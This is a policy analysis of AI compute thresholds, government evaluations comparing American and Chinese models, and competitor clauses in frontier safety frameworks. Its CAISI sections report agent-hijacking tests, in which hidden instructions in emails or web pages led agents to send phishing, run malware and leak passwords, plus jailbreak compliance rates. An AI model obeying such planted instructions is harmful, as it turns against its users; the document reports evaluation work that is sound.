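The Bureau gave two reasons for the number. Government experts agreed that models of that size would make it significantly easier to threaten national security, and controlling weaker models would achieve nothing because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. The Bureau conceded that the weaker models had "shown concerning capabilities", so foreign availability, rather than a lack of danger, explains why it did not set the threshold lower. Someone who cared only about reducing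 harm could accept both reasons, since a licence requirement does not reduce harm if people can get the same models elsewhere.

The rule's treatment of countries is harder to explain by danger alone. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied places could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence to anyone outside that group. France and Germany were among the 18, but Poland and Portugal were not.

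One test for the list was whether a government had acted to prevent the technology from leaking, which bears on danger. For chips, the other was a test of alliance, based on whether local companies would use AI in ways that served the security and diplomatic goals Washington shared with its partners. The export control law treats keeping America's technological lead as part of national security, so the Bureau had no need to disguise this aim.

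In *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of American AI policy, Rhodium Group infers three aims from the rule's design: to concentrate the training of the largest models in the United States and trusted countries, make other countries depend on American infrastructure, and preserve the American lead over China. Its evidence includes a requirement that large American cloud companies keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. This is an outsider's inference, but it fits the quotas and country lists better than an explanation based only on misuse.

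The rule had two exemptions for open-weight models, which worked differently. They reveal more about the roles of danger and advantage than the compute number does.

The first exempted open-weight models of any size. The Bureau reasoned that no known open-weight model had reached 10²⁶, that the best ones were weaker than the best closed models, and that for the moment the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It also noted that it generally did not require licences for published material.

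Because of the exemption for published weights, an American company with a powerful closed model would have needed a licence to give the weights to a company in Warsaw, and the Bureau would probably have refused. But the American company could have put the same weights on the internet for anyone to download, in Warsaw or Beijing, without one. The Bureau warned that a terrorist group with the weights of an advanced model could have permanent access to all its abilities, and publication would give such a group that access immediately. A rule designed only around danger, or only to stay ahead of China, would have covered publication at some level of ability. The exemption seems to come from a belief in the value of openness, together with a long-standing practice in export law.

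The second exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model. In effect, the control began at whichever of two numbers was higher:

control level = max(10²⁶, C_open)

Here C_open is the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best published open-weight model. If C_open were 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ could be exported freely, even though its training compute was twice the basic limit.

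The Bureau explained that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. Developers can make the same argument about danger when a rival's open-weight model already offers an ability. The reasoning is sound as a judgment about danger, but it also works as a judgment about advantage, because a country gains little by guarding what its rivals already have. The Bureau also said that it wanted to reduce the burden on developers of closed models. The exemption would have applied whichever country the open-weight model came from, so a strong release from a Chinese company could have lifted American controls on American models.

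The rule compared models by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which mostly measure general ability and so are better at showing who is ahead in AI than which models are dangerous. A closed model that was slightly worse than an open-weight one overall, but much better at designing pathogens, would still have been exempt. A rule meant only to prevent harm would have compared models on biology, hacking and other dangerous tasks. The use of general benchmarks suggests strategic thinking but doesn't prove it, because they were also easier to obtain.

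Some people who favoured controls saw no conflict between the aims. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, interviewed officials, companies and researchers and described a camp that wanted to keep advanced AI within a small group of allies. One of its arguments was that a race among many countries would leave everyone less time for testing, and another was that a lead is worth having. People who believed both would have supported much the same controls for either reason, so it is hard to say which reason was decisive.

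The rule had little practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced before enforcement began that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau told its officials not to enforce it and said a replacement would follow, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### Whose models cross the line

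If rivalry had shaped the numbers, one might expect them to fall more heavily on foreign developers. But counts of the models above 10²⁵ are inconsistent, and they do not establish how many belong to each country. The website Tech Jacks Solutions cited 12 notable models from April 2026 data by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI systems. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number at more than 30. Developers did not train 18 such models in a month, so the two counts probably follow different rules for which models to include.

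Some developers publish enough for anyone to do the calculation. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but it is built so that only about 37 billion of them take part in processing each token. The formula should count only those active parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

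That is a third of the European threshold. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the model was far above it.

The table gives the same calculation for three other open-weight models whose developers have published both figures.

| Model | Country | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | United States | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
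| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | China | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | China | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No |

None of the four reaches 10²⁶. They are a small sample from 2024 and 2025 and exclude closed models, whose compute outsiders mostly have to estimate. Newer Chinese models may well be above the European line. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, would cross it if its active parameters multiplied by its training tokens were about three times V3's figure. With as many active parameters as V3, it would need 45 trillion training tokens.

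Still, the European rule covers the American model and misses all three Chinese ones, which is the opposite of what an anti-Chinese threshold would do. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (The Star, 2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as companies that the EU's rules for foundation models would affect. Four are American, one is French and none is Chinese. They may not all have had a model above 10²⁵, since the EU also has lighter duties for smaller models.

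American companies had the most compute, so nearly any compute threshold would have fallen mainly on them. The effect of Europe's threshold on American companies is therefore weak evidence that Europe was targeting them.

The chip controls probably contributed to this pattern. Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek called its limited access to chips a significant obstacle and focused on getting the most out of those it had. A developer that learns to train a good model with little compute also stays below safety thresholds based on compute. Controls meant to hold China back may therefore have helped some Chinese models avoid a European safety rule.

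### Why the numbers have stayed put

A threshold that follows danger should change as the technology does. Suppose that 10²⁶ marked a particular dangerous ability in October 2023, and that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for it every nine months. By December 2026, 38 months later, the threshold should have fallen to:

10²⁶ ÷ 2^(38/9) ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Now suppose 10²⁶ was meant to stay just above the compute used for the largest models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the threshold should have risen to around 10²⁸. The two aims now call for thresholds more than a thousand times apart, and lawmakers in California and New York kept 10²⁶.

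Inertia explains this better than danger or rivalry. Reusing a familiar number avoids an argument, and a power of ten is easy to remember. A power of ten may even be a more honest choice than a precise figure, because nobody can say to within a factor of ten where the danger begins.

Concern about danger explains the low limit for biological models, the attention to unusually large models, and New York's clause on distillation. Rivalry explains the chip limits, the diffusion rule's list of favoured countries, and probably much of the pressure from France. California's revenue test and the exemption for open-weight models come more from a wish to protect small companies and open research.

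On this evidence, neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ is a criterion bent to serve national strategic aims when it appears in a safety rule. The European number, 10²⁵, is more doubtful because governments with companies to protect helped negotiate it. Drafts from late 2023 could settle the question if they showed that technical advisers had recommended, say, 3 × 10²⁴ and that ministers had raised it to exempt Mistral.

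## Do government evaluations treat domestic and foreign models alike?

CAISI mostly treats American and Chinese AI models alike when it measures their capabilities. It is less even-handed in choosing which models to report on publicly and whose propaganda to look for. Officials have also described the results more one-sidedly than the scores justify.

Every company-specific evaluation that NIST lists among the centre's publications since its renaming in June 2025 is of a Chinese company's models. American models appear in them only for comparison. The White House's AI Action Plan had asked for evaluations of Chinese models. The public can therefore read much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

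### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and others that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and it solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.

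CAISI found larger differences in security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page for someone else's AI agent to follow. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards), R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

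Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that this showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models, so it had no evidence about French or Korean ones. The American lead was also in closed models. In a score table that CAISI published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six of eight benchmarks, losing only on the two hacking tests.

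The difference between open and closed models may also partly explain the jailbreak and hijacking results. CAISI ran the models from locally stored weights rather than through their makers' services, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That can only apply to the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. A company that hosts its own model can add filters that downloaded weights lack. A separate result for gpt-oss would help show how much of the gap in results came from openness and how much from DeepSeek's training, but NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the American models.

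People tend to omit these details when they use the results. CNAS (2026) wrote in June that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely" to follow malicious instructions than American ones. By then the figure was nine months old, and DeepSeek had released V4 Pro.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and maths.

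The scores are slightly more favourable to Kimi K2 Thinking than that. On CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, it scored 50.5% against V3.1's 36.7%, though the two tied at 40% on another. On a maths test based on a Stanford tournament, it scored 93.1%, making half as many errors as V3.1 and beating every American model in the table. It was still well behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on the agentic hacking and software tasks, where a model must carry out a series of actions by itself.

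CAISI also reported that few people were using the model. A month after release, users had downloaded it a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. Download counts measure competition, which CAISI's mandate also covers, but they have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

### How CAISI reached eight months

CAISI's May 2026 estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing. In an exam, a student who solves hard questions deserves more credit than one who solves the same number of easy ones. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best fit the results, assuming that:

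chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 25% chance is odds of 1/3 and a 75% chance is odds of 3. CAISI converts abilities to a points scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving any given task and 400 multiply them by ten.

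GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 points, and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro has a 20% chance of solving (odds of 0.25), GPT-5.5 should have about a 78% chance (odds of about 3.5).

The table has the published scores. The odds ratio is GPT-5.5's odds divided by V4 Pro's. For CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, that is (0.71 ÷ 0.29) ÷ (0.32 ÷ 0.68), or about 5.2. GPT-5.4 mini is a cheaper American model.

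| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Odds ratio | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) | 5.2 | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 1.5 | 73% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 44% | 4.5 | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 1.3 | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 2.7 | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% | 4.4 | No result |
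| Maths | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% | Undefined | 90% |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 4.1 | 92% |

None of the defined ratios comes near 14, mainly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose both models always solve one third of the tasks and never solve another third. On the remaining third, V4 Pro succeeds 20% of the time and GPT-5.5 78%, an odds ratio of about 14. Their total scores are then 40% and 59%, an odds ratio of only about 2.2. CAISI's full calculation also used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, so these nine rows are not enough to reproduce the 460 points.

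The rows do show what the weighting does. CAISI gives equal weight to the five domains and, within a domain, to each benchmark. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each in the table, so each of those benchmarks counts for 20% of the total, while each maths test counts for less than 7%. A rough average, which multiplies the ratios and takes a root, gives about 2.6 for software and 1.9 for science. Pooling the three maths tests to get round the perfect score gives 2.2. For all five domains together:

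(5.2 × 2.6 × 1.9 × 4.4 × 2.2)^(1/5) ≈ 3.0

If all nine benchmarks counted equally, the average would be about 2.6. If CAISI had left out CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which account for half the weight and most of the American lead, it would be about 1.8.

### The quarrel over three benchmarks

Brand and Lambert (2026) criticised the evaluation on these grounds in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, published in Interconnects, a newsletter about open models. They blamed V4 Pro's low total on the same three benchmarks and objected to each. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and estimated the rest with its statistical model. PortBench is CAISI's own secret test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another language. CAISI calculated ARC-AGI-2 scores differently from the public leaderboard.

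CAISI committed to its test suite in advance, so it could not have run many tests and kept only the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It could still have chosen tests on which Chinese models were likely to do badly, because it had known since 2025 that DeepSeek was weakest at hacking and software. But there are good reasons to test both. Hacking is one of the dangers CAISI exists to measure, and a secret software test is useful because developers may have trained their models on the public ones.

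Comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini provides a better check. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini for a cost comparison because it was the only American model with similar public benchmark results at a similar price. If PortBench or the hacking puzzles were unfair to Chinese models in particular, GPT-5.4 mini should have done much better on them than V4 Pro. It scored 41% to V4 Pro's 44% on PortBench, and both scored 32% on the puzzles. These results suggest that the two tests separate the strongest models from cheaper ones, whichever country they come from, though one model is a small sample. The check does not cover ARC-AGI-2 because GPT-5.4 mini's run failed for technical reasons.

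DeepSeek's own claim of near-parity, which compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also looks more reasonable in this light. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the six benchmarks in the table that Brand and Lambert did not dispute. It lost by 14 to 17 percentage points on each of the three they disputed.

Brand and Lambert also object to the test conditions. CAISI gives each model a simple set of tools and a fixed budget of tokens, whereas programmers use coding tools, such as Claude Code, that developers train their models to work with. They point out that such benchmarks make it look impossible for AI to port whole applications, although the software project Bun has moved from one programming language to another with changes to a million lines of code. The objection is fair, but better tools would help American models as well, and nobody knows which side would gain more. Even Brand and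 Lambert disagree about how close the best open models are to the closed ones, with Brand thinking the gap is smaller.

CAISI took some steps to get the best performance from the Chinese models. It ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro at maximum reasoning effort with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. In its July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied for maths questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that maths scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt. An evaluator who wanted a Chinese model to score badly could have left the prompt out without many readers noticing.

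A better criticism is that the eight-month figure does not measure danger. Three of the five domains are maths, science and abstract reasoning, and none of the nine benchmarks tests whether a model could help with a biological weapon. The figure suits CAISI's job of tracking international competition, but it would be the wrong number for a regulator to use in deciding which models need safeguards.

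### Cost

In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this on one American model, which cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks than DeepSeek's best model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini.

By May 2026 the finding had reversed. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI listed this among its key findings, which is some evidence that it does not hide results that favour a Chinese company.

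The choice of comparison model can greatly change the cost difference an evaluation finds. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in summer 2026, compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, an American model with similar hacking ability. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4 Pro $0.28, a 45-fold difference. CAISI had excluded any American model that cost much more per token than V4 Pro, so it could not have found a difference that large. CAISI's method helps a buyer learn whether any American model is about as good and about as cheap, while the British comparison is more useful for judging how cheap an attack has become.

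### Other estimates of the gap

People often quote the gap between the best American and Chinese models as if it were the same as the gap between the best closed and open-weight models. The two overlap because most leading open-weight models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American. But OpenAI has released open weights, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
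|---|---|---|
| CAISI, V4 Pro, May 2026 | US and China, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | US and China, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | US and China, hacking only | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | US and China, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Closed and open-weight, general ability | 4 months on average |
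| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Closed and open-weight, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

The GLM-5.2 gaps are based on the release dates of the American models that CAISI found about equally capable. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on hacking, as did UK AISI in its tests of individual hacking skills. UK AISI used its own tasks, so the agreement makes it less likely that CAISI's hacking tests are slanted. On simulated network attacks, however, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5.

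CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro is eight months behind American models is a little high but consistent with Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between China and the United States. Whether the American lead is growing is more disputed. CAISI's chart shows that it is, whereas a rival index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In hacking, UK AISI found that the gap between closed and open-weight models, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025, had narrowed.

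Some of the disagreement comes from how evaluators convert scores into months of lag. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6's lag is eight months measured from GPT-5, the American model it narrowly outscored, and five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the next American model above it. The margin of error for its score runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released three days later.

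Percentage gaps can mislead even more. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but one could get a similar figure from CAISI's own results. On the three maths tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 98.3% and V4 Pro 96.3%, a gap of only two percentage points, but V4 Pro made more than twice as many mistakes. When a test becomes too easy for the best models, the percentage gap shrinks whether or not the weaker model is catching up.

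For public safety, the gap between closed and open-weight models is more useful than the gap between domestic and foreign ones. UK AISI describes the closed-to-open gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model. But CAISI sorts its charts by country, which is the natural choice for an agency that has to report on competition.

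### Whose safeguards were on

The GLM-5.2 report explains most clearly how CAISI handled safeguards, which include trained refusals and system-level measures such as filters. CAISI configured the models differently depending on what it wanted to measure.

| Test | American closed models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Trained refusals on, system-level safeguards off | Trained refusals on, no system-level safeguards |
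| How well its safeguards hold | Both on, as in the public version | Trained refusals on, no system-level safeguards |

Testing American models without their filters is even-handed when CAISI measures ability, because refusals would make them look weaker than they are. But the public versions keep their filters, so for someone worried about criminals, the fair comparison might be between the restricted American model and the unrestricted Chinese one. The American lead would then be smaller.

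In its safeguard tests, CAISI compared a finished American product with the bare weights of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That comparison is right for a hacker or business that downloads the weights, but it may be wrong for customers of Z.ai's own online service, where the company could add filters. CAISI acknowledges that tests of that service might give different results, especially on security.

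Even so, GLM-5.2 did fairly well. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and chose the most effective one for each scenario, but none succeeded. When an automated system kept inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. It refused most openly malicious requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without stating a bad intention. On sensitive biology questions, it was much laxer than the American models but stricter than other Chinese ones.

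CAISI published evidence that not every Chinese model is easy to hijack, less than a year after the 2025 results for DeepSeek, which on their own might have suggested otherwise. If The Information's reporting is right, CAISI was under close political supervision at the time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays The Information's October report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI six months earlier, and that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

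CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI was much narrower. Moonshot had not yet released the model as open weights, and the way it hosted the model meant the institutes could run only some of their tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from one benchmark, ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Both institutes say this makes the estimate less certain than those for other models.

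Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points between models means little. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious kind of exploit, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and the best American models completed it six or seven times.

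### Whose propaganda counts

CAISI's evaluations are most clearly uneven in their choice of political questions. CAISI asks American and foreign models the same questions about subjects that are sensitive in China, and counts how many Chinese Communist Party talking points appear in the answers. None of its published evaluations tests for American government talking points.

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This pattern suggests that the company was complying with the law in its home market more than trying to persuade foreigners. An American business using the model in English would see little of the problem. The 2025 finding that DeepSeek repeated "four times as many" party narratives as American models is harder to interpret, because NIST's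 summary does not give the underlying rates, which could be 8% and 2% or 80% and 20%.

Researchers without CAISI's mandate have found similar bias. China Media Project (2025) found that R1-0528 increasingly gave stock official answers to sensitive questions about China. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Promptfoo, an American security firm, had put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek and found propaganda answers even in the open-weight version. The bias is real, and a test that detects it is not unfair merely because the US government likes the result.

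CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation also left out some American models. Hansen (2025) pointed out that it did not include Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, although Grok had produced misinformation and hateful language. CAISI might have had practical reasons for choosing only OpenAI and Anthropic models, but adding Grok would have better shown how much American models vary.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a more symmetrical design in *Hawkish AI?*, which gave American, European and Chinese models the same foreign-policy decisions on subjects such as deterrence, alliances and military intervention. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2 tended to recommend escalation, as did Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small model from Meta. If the researchers had tested only Chinese models, they might have attributed this tendency to China, even though some American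 models share it.

CAISI's 2026 reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no test of political narratives, which makes them easier to defend as safety evaluations.

### China's tests of its own models

Chinese regulators also test for political content, under the 2023 rules on socialist values and TC260's requirements on forbidden questions, but they have the opposite idea of a good answer. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* reports that companies comply by building the values into training and adding keyword filters. The group campaigns against Chinese censorship, but its description fits the results of the outside tests.

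A model cannot satisfy both governments on some questions. If it gives the Chinese government's account of the Tiananmen Square massacre, it does well in a Chinese evaluation but badly in an American one. Both governments might be measuring a physical danger when they test whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent, but neither is doing so when it asks about Tiananmen.

Most of what Chinese testers look for is less ideological. In July 2026, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a new benchmark. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the benchmark will cover 31 risks and score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The content safety and value alignment categories could easily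 include political tests. But the benchmark will also check for jailbreaks, leaked data and invented facts, which worry American testers too.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has run safety tests since April 2024 and began a new round in 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* rates them best among three Chinese programmes for how regularly they are updated, partly because an industry alliance helps get developers to take part.

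Chinese companies publish few safety results of their own. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run private tests. The count also includes every release, so a company that puts out many minor versions would look bad even if it tested its main models carefully. Without the same count for American developers, the figure doesn't show how Chinese companies compare with them.

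Z.ai handled its new GLM-5.3 more cautiously. In August 2026 it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is short, but Z.ai publicly treated its own model as dangerous, which suggests that China's rivals are not alone in seeing a safety problem.

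### Europe as a third tester

European governments have less reason to favor either country's models. In October, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant. It warned that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives through a chatbot without knowing that it used a Chinese model.

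## Do dangerous-capability thresholds move with competition?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all let competitors' behaviour affect how strong their own safeguards must be, but it has less effect on the level of ability they count as dangerous. For its biological weapons threshold, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline. These baselines would not change if a Chinese company released a model as capable as an American company's. The American company would still have to class its own model as dangerous, but it could argue for weaker safeguards.

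### What the frameworks allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, and one with "Critical" capability opens new ones. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

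Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements in that situation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the statement and lists four conditions for such a change in the next sentence. Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Before a deployment, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other things, when judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to that step, so a rival's release could influence the judgement without any announcement.

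OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators in California and the EU. Its section on accepting risk covers the scale and probability of harm and the strength of the safeguards, but does not mention competitors.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the company more discretion to take competitors into account. Staff who assess misuse risk may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If a similar model has few safeguards, staff can conclude that releasing Google DeepMind's own model adds little risk. The company may also accept weaker protection against theft of a model's weights than it recommends, if that protection matches what others apply to similar models. It does not promise to announce such decisions or to keep its protections stronger than the weakest competitor's.

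Anthropic has changed its position most. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace the clause on competitors through three versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2023 version, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the third version, of February 2026, Anthropic instead commits to a weaker set of safeguards whatever others do, and adopts stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It also dropped language implying that it would pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable.

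The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies extra requirements if the industry-wide risk is high and the company goes ahead partly because competitors' models pose the risk anyway. The company must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument about competitors plays a major role, the decision needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors.

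Another of Anthropic's commitments depends on its lead over competitors. If it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a Chinese developer caught up, Anthropic would therefore no longer have to delay, even if nobody had learned anything new about the danger.

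In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that sorts models into three zones by their own risk. Developers can deploy a green-zone model with routine monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers should suspend development of a red-zone model, its deployment, or both. A rival's release does not by itself move a model from red to yellow. But a strict rule is easier to adopt when it is unlikely to block a valuable product, and the laboratory does not sell one of the world's leading chatbots.

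### Does one company's restraint reduce the risk?

The case for competitor clauses is that safeguards may achieve nothing if misusers can go elsewhere. Suppose 100 people want to use company A's model for an attack, and an unrestricted model would let 5% of them succeed. Company B offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. If A blocks all 100 and they all switch to B, five attacks succeed anyway, and A has only annoyed its honest customers. But if 40 of them give up, because they have not heard of B's model or cannot run it, A's safeguards prevent:

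40 × 0.05 = 2 attacks

A company that wants to relax its safeguards therefore needs evidence about how easily people switch. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise seems to call for such evidence, though OpenAI does not define "meaningfully".

The objection is that the least careful developer ends up setting the level for everyone. For example, if safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, company A might score 90 and its rival 40. A could then drop to 41 if it had to stay more protective than its rival, or to 40 if it only had to match it. If the rival releases an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can cheaply remove, its score is close to zero, and staying above it requires very little. A's safeguards would then depend almost entirely on its own judgement about overall risk.

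Anthropic's argument is broader because it concerns pausing development as well as filtering requests. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which a careful company pauses, careless ones continue, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, and they think keeping an unrealistic promise would have been worse than dropping it openly, partly because the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

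They worry, though, that a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment will not have the same effect as an actual pause, which would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act. They also worry that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. And they think that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

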